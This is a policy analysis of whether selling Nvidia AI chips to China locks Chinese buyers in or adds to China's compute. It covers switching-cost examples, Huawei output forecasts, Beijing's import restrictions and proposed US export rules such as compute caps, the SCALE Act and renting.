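A buyer switches when the value of changing exceeds its cost. All the dollar figures in this example are illustrative. A Chinese company has to choose chips for three years of work, and it compares two totals:

Cost of staying = A + p × L

Cost of moving = B + S − G

A is the cost of doing a company's work on American chips, and B is the cost of doing it on Chinese ones. S is the one-off cost of moving the software, and G is any government subsidy. The company puts the probability that Washington will cut off its supplies at p, and a cutoff would cost it L in delayed projects and lost customers.

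Suppose that A and B are both $1 billion, that moving the software costs $200 million, and that a cut-off would cost $600 million. Equal values for A and B are a reasonable starting point because Huawei's 910C may be cheaper than Nvidia's Hopper chips roughly in proportion to its lower performance. In 2025 ITIF cited analysts who expected the 910C to cost 60–70% as much as an H100, and estimates of its performance range from about 60% to 75% of a Hopper chip's.

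| Situation | Cost of staying ($ million) | Cost of moving ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy and no fear of a cut-off | 1,000 | 1,200 | Stay |
| Better tools reduce the cost of moving software to $50 million | 1,000 | 1,050 | Stay, narrowly |
| Chinese chips become 25% cheaper | 1,000 | 950 | Move |
| The government pays a $250 million subsidy | 1,000 | 950 | Move |
| The company sees a 40% chance of a cut-off | 1,240 | 1,200 | Move |
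| A further downgrade makes the work 25% dearer on American chips | 1,250 | 1,200 | Move |
| The government forbids American chips | Not available | 1,200 | Move |

Lock-in is worth $200 million in this example, so the customer will stay even if Nvidia is up to 20% worse value than Huawei. Small changes can also combine to make the customer leave, as when better tools have reduced the cost of moving to $50 million and there is a one-in-ten chance of a cut-off.

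The same discount is also more likely to make a larger buyer switch, because the cost of moving depends mostly on how much software a company has and much less on how many chips it buys. If Chinese chips were 10% cheaper, this company would save $100 million and stay, while a company with the same software and ten times as many chips would save $1 billion and leave.

Many companies will move only part of their work to Chinese chips. Suppose training and inference each account for half of a company's chips, but moving training costs $160 million and moving inference costs $40 million. If Chinese chips are 10% cheaper, moving either job saves $50 million. The company moves inference and keeps training on Nvidia, which is roughly what Chinese developers have done.

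The company pays the cost of moving only once. If a ban forces it to move and Washington later lifts the ban, its two options will each cost $1 billion, and Nvidia will have lost its advantage. The lock-in argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the original bans than as a reason to resume sales.

The economist Réka Juhász found an effect of this kind in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), a study of the Napoleonic Wars. The parts of France that the blockade protected most from British competition built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity and kept their lead after peace returned. The comparison with China is imperfect because French manufacturers could get spinning machines, while Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

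### How weak a chip can hold its buyers

These advocates would all still limit what China can buy. Huang told senators in December that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. A chip for China must therefore be good enough to keep customers away from Huawei but weak enough to protect the American lead. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) tried to define that range by proposing that Washington allow sales only of chips slightly better than the best that China can make in commercial quantities.

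By that standard, the H20 was a poor choice for training. It has about a fifth of the computing speed of Huawei's 910C, but its memory is faster, so it could still attract buyers for inference. The H200 beats the 910C on both measures, so it is much more likely to keep customers, but it also adds much more to China's compute. Huawei plans to double the computing power of its chips with each generation, starting with the Ascend 960 in 2027, so Nvidia would need permission to sell better chips each time to keep its customers.

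Patel also challenged Huang for saying both that Chinese buyers would choose Nvidia because its chips are better and that China already has all the compute it needs. If the chips are better, buying them gives China more compute. Huang replied that they are better because they are easier to program, and that people without a better choice take the one they have. His reply explains why customers would come back to Nvidia, but it doesn't address the worry about compute. When Patel asked him to acknowledge that downside, Huang turned to the harm of losing the market.

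### An unreliable supplier

Washington restricted the H100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. A Chinese company that planned around any of them had to change its plans. In the example above, the company leaves once it thinks the chance of a cut-off is higher than one in three, and it could reasonably think that after three restrictions in three years.

Both sides of the debate use this history. ITIF and Castro argue that the controls drove customers away, so Washington should stop changing the rules. Egan argues that those customers won't depend on American chips again, so selling can't create lock-in. They can both be right, because changing the rules may have been a mistake that selling chips now can't undo.

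Huang thinks it is "not too late". A long period of steady sales might restore some trust, but no president can promise that the next one will keep allowing sales, and leading members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls. Chinese dependence also appeals to Washington partly because the US could threaten to cut off supplies, and Chinese buyers know that. Lutnick's remark about addiction made matters worse. Chinese leaders called it insulting, Tom's Hardware reported.

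Even successful sales would give Washington less control than the word "addicted" suggests. Egan compares AI chips to generators, which keep producing power even if their maker stops selling them. Cutting off sales would stop a Chinese company from expanding, but the chips it already had would keep working. She would prefer renting out computing power or selling access to American models, because the seller can stop providing those at any time.

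### When Beijing overrides the buyer

Lock-in depends on buyers being free to choose their chips, and no plausible cost of rewriting software would outweigh a government order to use domestic ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Beijing's plan to build its own AI supply chain is much older than the American chip controls, and that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei, with foreign chips filling the gaps.

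China has done this before with card payments. It kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for years while a national network, UnionPay, improved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Merchants put up with worse service in the meantime. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024.

Sacks conceded in December 2025 that Beijing would probably refuse the H200, but he thought this supported his reasoning because it suggested that Chinese officials also believed American chips would hold Huawei back. That is a fair inference, though they may also worry about security or sudden cut-offs. But if Chinese officials do share his view, they have a reason to block the purchases, and the policy fails if they do.

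Huang answers that the United States should at least compete. "If we lose it, we lose it," he told Patel. "But why do we concede it?" An open offer, however, lets Beijing admit American chips when Chinese factories fall short and shut them out when Huawei has chips to sell. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes China's strategy as using American chips while it builds up its own industry. China would then get the extra compute that opponents of the sales fear, and Huawei would lose few of the customers that supporters hope to take from it.

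## Whether sales displace Chinese chips: domestic output and Beijing's response

Opponents of the sales count every American chip that reaches China as an addition to its compute, while supporters count it as an order that Huawei lost. How far each side is right depends on displacement, the extent to which imported chips replace Chinese ones instead of adding to China's total. Displacement was probably close to zero in 2026, because Chinese factories could not make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing steered the few H200s it admitted towards work that Chinese chips do badly.

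### When an import replaces a Chinese chip

Suppose that Chinese factories can make 400,000 AI chips a year, that Nvidia offers 300,000 equally fast ones, and that buyers take Nvidia's first.

| Chips that buyers want | Chinese chips sold without imports | Chinese chips sold with imports | Added to China's total | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
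| 400,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

If buyers want a million chips, Chinese factories can't make enough to meet demand. They sell everything they make with or without Nvidia, so imports add to China's total supply. If buyers want only 400,000, each imported chip replaces one that a Chinese factory would have sold.

Imports can displace Chinese chips later even if a shortage keeps them from doing so this year. Without the imports, buyers who wanted a million chips would have bid more for the Chinese ones. Suppose they would have paid $2,000 more for each of 400,000 Chinese chips, or $800 million in all. If Huawei had spent that money on new production lines, at $8,000 for each chip of yearly capacity, it would have made 100,000 more chips in every following year. The imports would then give China 300,000 extra chips at once, but the lost production would cancel that gain after three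 more years. Chinese factories would also gain less experience, which would reduce later output further because factories waste fewer chips as they make more of them.

All this assumes that money can buy capacity. If Huawei can't get the machines at any price, the extra $800 million adds little to its output, and the imports barely reduce China's later chip supply.

### What limits Chinese factories

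American rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best-established process is called 7-nanometre, a generation Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Making more advanced chips is hard without machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells those machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and spoils more chips.

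Forecasts of how many Ascend chips Huawei can make depend on the yield, the share of chips that work. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, Chris McGuire tried two sets of assumptions. In the generous one, 30% of the processors on a silicon wafer work and 75% survive packaging. If a wafer holds 80 processors, 24 of them work. Huawei's 910C needs two, so they make 12 pairs, of which nine become finished chips. In the harsher set, with 10% and 50%, the same wafer gives two finished chips. Neither Huawei nor its manufacturer, SMIC, publishes its yields, so forecasts can differ widely.

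Huawei also makes more than 50 million phone chips a year, which compete with AI chips for SMIC's advanced production lines. McGuire assumed that AI chips get between a quarter and a half of those lines' capacity.

High-bandwidth memory may have limited Huawei's output more than the supply of processors did. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million processors in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. Washington had restricted exports of this memory in December 2024. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

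Huawei probably obtained nearly three million TSMC processors through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. That is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, which use two processors each. Huawei could therefore ship many chips for a couple of years without using processors made by SMIC, so sales figures alone can't show how well SMIC is doing.

### The two roadmaps

In 2025, Nvidia and Huawei both published plans for their chips up to 2028. McGuire compared the chips by TPP and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expected the gap to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. In the ChinaTalk interview he had put it at 26 times, so the figure depends heavily on which chips are compared.

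TPP also overstates the advantage of Blackwell chips. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about three times as fast as the 910C. That is still a large gap, and McGuire expects the gap in memory bandwidth to widen as well, with Nvidia four to eight times ahead.

Huawei's Ascend 950 series, due in 2026, would have a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei gave its speed as one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, two-thirds of the 910C's and half of the H200's. McGuire took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or even all of the processors in the older chips. But he also said in the interview that Huawei might be moving from two processors per chip to one. A company short of manufacturing capacity might reasonably do this to get more chips from each wafer, so the lower speed is weak evidence of failure.

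Industry analysts quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) rated Huawei's Ascend 950 series as roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures". One of those measures may be 4-bit calculation, which the 950 series supports and the H200 does not. Huawei does not plan to pass the H200 on 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth until the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, and a planned successor joins 8,192. McGuire doesn't dispute that this works, and Biden administration officials assumed in their own analysis that China could link chips without losing performance. He objects that Huawei would build too few of these systems. Even on his highest production forecast, it would have built fewer than 5,000 of the first system and about 600 of the second by 2027, while Nvidia would have built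 almost 300,000 of its 72-chip racks.

Counting systems exaggerates the gap because the two companies' systems differ so much in size. Huawei's systems would contain about 6.8 million chips in total and Nvidia's about 21 million, a ratio of roughly three to one. But Nvidia's chips would also be several times as fast, so McGuire's conclusion that Huawei can't match Nvidia's total output by 2027 still holds.

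McGuire is defending controls he worked on, but companies that want to sell to China also have reasons to skew these comparisons. Washington has been more willing to approve a chip when China seems to have a similar one. McGuire says this gives American companies an incentive to "completely overhype" Huawei, and Huang had just called China "nanoseconds behind".

### Forecasts against results

The forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 differed by a factor of four or more.

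| Forecast of Huawei AI chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | none given | none given |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | 300,000 | none given |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 700,000 | none given |
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

CNAS averaged two of these estimates, after adjusting for chip speed, to estimate that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. SemiAnalysis's 300,000 chips equal about 230,000 H200s, and Bloomberg's 700,000 equal about 555,000. CNAS treated the average as China's entire output because it assumed Huawei would use all the available memory. It warned that output could be much higher if China solved its memory problem.

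Huawei's output seems to have been higher than estimated. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei thus passed the Commerce Department's figure for all of 2025 by the middle of that year, and SemiAnalysis's figure for all of 2026 by the middle of 2026.

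If Huawei keeps up the same pace, it will ship about 1.14 million chips in 2026. That would equal 580,000 H200s if they were all 950s and 870,000 if they were all 910Cs. Either total is well above CNAS's forecast, even before adding other Chinese makers' chips. IFP's figure for Chinese output, which it used to calculate its ratio of American to Chinese compute, was probably also too low. McGuire's central case of a million chips came closest.

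These comparisons need some caution because IDC counts shipments rather than production. Huawei may have shipped chips from its TSMC-made stock, and some of the chips shipped could be slower models than the 910C or the 950.

The claim that Huawei makes only a small fraction of Nvidia's output proved more accurate than most forecasts of Huawei's volume. In McGuire's high case, Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, with 4% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce that year. At the actual pace of 1.14 million chips, the figure is a little over 2% by the same calculation.

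### Who sells what in China

By IDC's count, Nvidia was still the largest supplier in China in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips and 34% of the market. Huawei had 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more chips than in the first half of 2025.

Nvidia's share is puzzling, because the company had sold almost no licensed chips in China by then. Huang has said that its share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips is effectively nothing. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia may not sell there. Smuggled chips probably explain part of the total. But Epoch AI estimated that only about 280,000 were smuggled in 2025, so most of the 678,000 were more likely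 weaker cards that need no licence. In that case, Nvidia's share of China's new computing power was well below 34%.

Other figures put Huawei ahead. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei had about 40% each in 2025, and forecast that in 2026 Nvidia would fall to 8% and Huawei would reach 50%. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, and the company conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Bernstein's forecast looks too extreme compared with IDC's count, though the two would be closer if IDC had left out cheap cards and smuggled chips.

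Huawei does not publish its AI chip revenue, but its total revenue was $126 billion in its latest financial year, compared with almost $216 billion for Nvidia. Huawei's size bears on the claim that American sales starve it of research money, because it can pay for chip research out of its phone and network business. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200-generation sales in the autumn of 2026 equalled about 2% of Huawei's yearly revenue. Beijing has also committed as much as $70 billion in subsidies to China's chip industry, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy*.

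### Signs of a shortage

Chinese companies have been trying to buy far more chips than they can get. By October 2026 they had ordered more than six million of Nvidia's licence-free RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia reportedly expected to make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and told partners they might get 5–10% of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a report with an even lower figure.

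Orders like these overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order ten times what they need. Prices are better evidence of demand, and by the autumn both H200 servers and Huawei's chips had become much more expensive. Huawei could not have raised its prices that much if it were losing many sales to imports.

This puts China in 2026 close to the top row of the example, where each imported chip adds to China's total supply. The lock-in argument then depends on imports reducing Chinese output later, because Huawei would miss out on investment and experience. That loss also looks small given Huawei's finances and Beijing's subsidies, at least while chipmaking machines and memory are harder to get than money.

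### How Beijing restricted American chips

At the end of July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied the chip had any. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work.

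In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card Nvidia designed for China. Companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. Nvidia could sell the card without an American licence or a payment to the US government, so Beijing can't have been objecting to Washington's terms for the H20. In November Reuters reported that China had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money.

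Beijing never published a ban on the H200. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter China, while other officials told technology companies to avoid buying it "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and research. CNAS compares this with 2021, when Chinese officials restricted fertiliser exports through customs inspections, which they could tighten or loosen at will.

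Beijing then lowered the quantities it was willing to discuss. Early in 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s between them, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies had not placed orders. By July, The Information reported, officials were telling companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training models, and that the total might be below 200,000. For inference, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips first (AsiaOne). Even 200,000 H200s would be far more than the number that had reached the mainland by November.

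Beijing can limit how many Chinese chips the H200 displaces by having companies use it for training and use domestic chips for inference. Huawei's chips are a poor substitute for the H200 in training, but Chinese factories can supply the much larger number of chips needed to serve customers. Officials also considered requiring companies to buy a certain number of Chinese chips with every H200 order. Under such a rule, H200 sales would create demand for Huawei's chips, the opposite of what supporters of the sales intend.

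### The argument inside China

Wang and Delach studied how Chinese writers discussed the H200 in an article on the site of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They read official newspapers and commentary close to policymakers, so the study shows which arguments were respectable in China but gives only indirect evidence of what persuaded officials.

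The case for buying was that Chinese companies have engineers, ideas and customers but lack compute. In July 2025 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chips then available to China were inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters. Securities Times, a financial newspaper, wrote that chips such as the H100 and H200 were still better suited to heavy training.

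Opponents replied that Washington could cut off the supply again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. In December 2025, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage to trust. It also noted that Chinese AI chips had entered official procurement lists. Other writers worried that imports would deprive domestic chipmakers of the customers and practical experience they needed. State media repeated the fear of backdoors.

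The same People's Daily interview warned against buying Nvidia's chips because the company uses CUDA to lock in its customers, and it called for a Chinese set of programming tools. David Sacks and Jensen Huang use the same lock-in argument in favor of selling to China.

### Bargaining, industrial policy or fear

Beijing's conduct fits three explanations to different degrees. One is that it was bargaining, as McGuire supposed it was over the H20. CNAS suggested that vagueness about the H200 gave Beijing leverage before a summit between Trump and Xi. But Beijing was still holding back most of the chips six months after the summit in May 2026. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. If so, it was giving up a lot for a concession that Trump had publicly ruled out.

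Beijing's fear of sabotage or surveillance has some basis. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, it pointed to calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location, which the Chip Security Act would require. Washington sees this as a way to curb smuggling, but Beijing sees it as a way to track the chips. Security worries explain the restrictions on government work and state-funded data centres quite well. They don't explain as well why ByteDance is allowed to train models on H200s but is expected to prefer Huawei's chips for answering its users, since inference on foreign chips is no more exposed than training.

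Industrial policy explains more of Beijing's behavior than either of the other two motives. It accounts for the block on a harmless workstation card, the reservation of inference for Chinese chips, the proposed quota, and the willingness to admit H200s where domestic makers had nothing as good. It also leaves room for a little bargaining, because unpublished restrictions are easy to trade away. Fear of another American cut-off also gives Beijing a reason to favor domestic chips, and officials probably don't separate that fear from industrial policy.

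### What has run on Chinese chips

If Chinese developers could train leading models on Huawei's chips, Beijing would have little reason to allow any H200 imports. So far, the evidence that developers can use Huawei's chips is much stronger for inference than for training.

DeepSeek adapted V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips in April 2026, which shows that a leading Chinese model can serve users on Chinese hardware. Huawei's tests with the earlier R1 had suggested the same. The adaptation doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, believed DeepSeek and Huawei were probably putting "significant effort" into training future models on them.

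The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as the authorities had encouraged, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

In May 2025 Huawei researchers described Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters that they trained on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend processors, using around 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. The model was slightly larger than DeepSeek's V3, so training at that size is possible on Huawei's chips. But unlike ordinary customers, the researchers worked at the same company as the chips' designers. In January 2026 Zhipu AI, an outside company, announced that it had trained an image generator,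 GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware, though that model had only about 16 billion parameters.

In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described the same division, with Chinese chips holding more than half of the home market and Nvidia still dominating the training of the strongest models.

### Whether the ban helped Huawei

Huawei was making AI chips before the United States restricted Nvidia's sales. It launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before those restrictions, and on paper the chip was then the most powerful of its kind in the world, according to McGuire in the ChinaTalk interview. U.S. controls on what Huawei could buy clearly set it back by cutting it off from TSMC, which had manufactured the chip. By McGuire's account, Huawei then made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it made that year was substantially worse.

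Controls on what Nvidia could sell sent customers to Huawei. According to Huang, Nvidia had already lost much of its Chinese market share by May 2025, before Beijing began openly blocking American chips, so the American restrictions probably caused much of the decline. However, Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, seven months before the H20 ban, that Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the chip.

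The H20 ban lasted only three months. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and for most of that time Washington was willing to license the H20 but Beijing did not want it. The ban still mattered because it proved that supplies could stop overnight, and opponents of buying the chips cited this for months afterwards.

IDC's figures also give a rough measure of how well Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 between the two half-years, while Huawei's rose by no more than 270,000. If the lost chips were all H20s and the added ones all 910Cs, Huawei more than replaced the lost computing speed, because a 910C is about five times as fast. But it replaced only about two-fifths of the lost memory bandwidth, on which inference depends. China would then have been better equipped for training in theory, although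 few developers trusted the 910C's software for it. It would have been worse equipped for inference, which Beijing had reserved for Chinese chips.

Lifting the restrictions now would probably not reverse Beijing's course. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects China to pursue self-sufficiency and eventually exports "regardless of whether Nvidia can sell its chips in China". Phelix Lee of Morningstar doesn't expect Chinese developers to switch abruptly to Ascend. Both views are consistent with the government wanting to end China's reliance on Nvidia while Chinese companies still need its chips.

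## Rules between a ban and open sales

Several proposals would let Nvidia sell China some chips while protecting the American lead. They differ mainly in what officials would have to measure.

| Rule | What sets the limit | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | The speed or memory bandwidth of each chip | The chip's specifications |
| Generation lag | How long ago the chip was America's best | When each generation came out |
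| Compute cap | China's total compute as a share of America's | How many chips each country has, makes, imports and smuggles |
| Parity | The best chip that China makes in quantity | The performance and output of Chinese chips, and demand for them |
| Renting | Who uses the chips, and for what | Who owns each customer, and what jobs it runs |

Some critics reject all of these rules. Chris McGuire wants to ban all AI chip exports to China. McGuire thinks no export policy can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown any policy that focuses on hardware.

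### A fixed ceiling

BIS has used fixed ceilings since 2022, and it can apply one with little more than a chip's data sheet. A bipartisan group of senators wants to write a fixed ceiling into law. Their SAFE Chips Act would for 30 months limit Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China to chips at about the level of the H20 and MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*.

Chipmakers can design around whatever a ceiling measures, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. A ceiling also goes out of date. Supporters of selling would object that the H20 is already too slow to keep customers who train models from moving to Huawei, and supporters of denial would object that a ceiling doesn't limit the number of chips.

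### A set lag behind the newest chips

Under a lag rule, China may buy whatever was the best American chip a set time ago. The administration has never published such a rule, but its officials used this reasoning when they defended the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and the H200 as about 18 months behind the newest.

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) see this as a return to older thinking. They write that before 2022, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration, in which Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary, instead tried to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

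A lag rule needs little data, but someone has to decide when a chip generation starts. If the count began when American buyers started moving to Blackwell in early 2025, an 18-month lag would have allowed Blackwell sales to China by the autumn of 2026, but the US government still refuses to allow them.

The main weakness of a lag rule is that the limit rises as Nvidia improves, even if Huawei doesn't. The H200 is already faster than the 910C, and Phillips-Robins and Tan expect Nvidia's lead to grow. Supporters of denial would object to the rising limit and to the lack of a cap on the number of chips sold. Supporters of selling would object that Nvidia must always compete with an old product, which will matter more if Huawei starts to catch up.

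### A cap on total compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan would protect America's lead in total compute instead of a one-generation gap between chips. They point out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, so a country with enough older chips can compete with a country that has newer ones.

They estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI compute as China, and they would let exports reduce that to about 8 or 9 times. They would also allow only chips about as good as the latest ones widely available from Chinese makers. Their proposal takes the administration's decision to sell as given and tries to limit the risk. The January 2026 rule also has a cap, but it limits exports of each model to a share of that model's American sales, so it doesn't set a limit on the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

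Representative John Moolenaar had proposed in August 2025 to cap China's compute at 10% of America's, counting chips made in China as well as imports. In a letter that December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) said it cared more about total compute than about single machines because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms a comparable Nvidia system but uses more than five times as many chips.

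### The same order under a lag rule and a cap

If Chinese companies wanted to buy a million American chips a year for two years, a lag rule would let them buy H200s in the first year and B300s in the second, after Nvidia had released a newer generation. A cap would instead limit China's total compute to 10% of America's.

The example measures compute in H200s, counting a B300 as 2.25 H200s based on its 8-bit speed. The United States starts with 20 million and China with 2 million, a ratio within the range Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate. American companies add 12 million in the first year, close to IFP's forecast for 2026, and 20 million in the second. Chinese factories add 600,000 in the first year and 1 million in the second. The example leaves out smuggling and the loss of chips that wear out.

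The cap leaves room for these imports:

- Year one: 10% × 32,000,000 − 2,000,000 − 600,000 = 600,000
- Year two: 10% × 52,000,000 − 3,200,000 − 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

| | Lag rule | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that China may import in year one | 1 million | 600,000 |
| Compute that China may import in year two | 2.25 million | 1 million |
| China's total after two years | 6.85 million | 5.2 million |
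| Ratio of American to Chinese compute after two years | 7.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Over the two years, the lag rule lets in about twice as much compute as the cap. Under the lag rule, China buys a million chips each year, and the second million are much faster. Under the cap, each faster chip uses more of the allowance, so in year two China could import a million H200s or about 440,000 B300s.

A cap isn't always the stricter rule. According to CNAS, American compute has historically tripled each year. If it grew from 20 million to 60 million in the first year, the cap would allow 3.4 million H200s, more than three times what China wanted to buy. Supporters of denial would object that a fixed ratio lets China's compute grow as fast as America's. If American companies added only 6 million, the cap would allow none, and supporters of selling would object that Nvidia could lose its Chinese customers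 because American companies had built fewer data centres.

The allowance is also a small difference between large estimates, so errors in those estimates can change it a lot. If smugglers brought in 480,000 chips, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, the first year's allowance would fall from 600,000 to 120,000. If officials overestimated China's existing stock by 30%, they would block every sale.

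Errors that large are likely, since forecasts of Huawei's output for 2025 alone differed by a factor of four. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce a yearly estimate of the American advantage. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial research, and that a mistake in a yearly figure would affect a whole year of orders. The chips would then stay in use for several more years.

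Officials would use intelligence and industry data to set the ratio, making it stricter if they most fear underestimating China and looser if they most fear losing harmless sales. This is sensible advice, but supporters and opponents of selling the chips disagree about which mistake is worse, so they would have the same argument again over the ratio.

### Chips slightly better than China's own

A parity rule ties the export limit to what Chinese factories can make. In April 2026, Moolenaar introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, with both a parity rule and a compute cap. Under the draft text, an exported American chip could be at most 10% better than the best qualifying Chinese one. A Chinese chip would qualify only if it were in regular production in China and met at least 25% of demand from China and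 other adversary countries, so Beijing could not raise the limit with a prototype.

Officials would also reject a sale by default if it would raise those countries' total compute above 5% of America's. That total includes chips their companies rent abroad.

The bill's stated aims include "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware", which is the lock-in argument. But its limits would probably stop almost all sales. If the 910C were the benchmark, an American chip could have a TPP of about 13,200 and a memory bandwidth of about 3.5 terabytes a second. The H100 is too fast, the H20 has too much bandwidth, and the H200 fails on both. (This assumes that the Commerce Department would apply the 10% margin to each measure separately.)

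The 910C might not qualify. TSMC probably made many of its processors, and the draft excludes chips made outside the adversary countries. Huawei's whole range made up 28% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so it may be that no single model reaches 25% of demand. If no Chinese chip qualified, officials would have to refuse every application. Phillips-Robins and Tan also estimate China's ratio at 8–11%, which is already over the 5% limit.

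A supporter of selling would therefore object that the SCALE Act is close to a ban. The draft also says that nothing in it requires officials to approve a licence. A supporter of denial might object that the limit normally can't fall and rises whenever Huawei improves, so China would get better American chips as a reward for making better chips of its own.

The SCALE Act also needs more data than any of the other proposals. Each quarter, the Commerce Department would have to estimate how many chips are installed in China and how many of those are imports. It would also have to count the chips that Chinese companies own or can rent elsewhere.

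### Small shipments under licences that can be withdrawn

Four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips sold would matter far more than the chip model. He thought Washington could release the chips slowly without a formula, because a licence can specify a quantity and an expiry date, and officials can revoke it at any time. They could also withhold each approval until Beijing delivered something in return, such as rare earths.

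The administration had already done something similar in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates deals for millions of Nvidia chips. Six months later, the Commerce Department approved the first 35,000.

Phillips-Robins expected the United States to keep a large lead if it sold China a couple of hundred thousand H200s, but not if it sold several million. He argued that many of the chips in the smaller sale would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

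Officials need little more than records of licences and deliveries to run this policy, but they also have to want to hold chips back. Deliveries in 2026 were even smaller than Phillips-Robins had suggested, mostly because of Beijing. Washington may have licensed as many as a million chips, so the low deliveries are little evidence that it would limit sales itself.

People who want to deny China the chips would object to using a security control as leverage in negotiations, particularly since revoking a licence doesn't switch off chips that have already arrived. Supporters of selling would also object, arguing that Chinese companies won't build their software around a supplier whose next shipment depends on a dispute over magnets.

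### Renting instead of selling

Moolenaar's August 2025 letter also proposed letting Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies, under the same performance limit as sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP said the cloud companies would check who their customers were, keep a record of each job, and block military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model.

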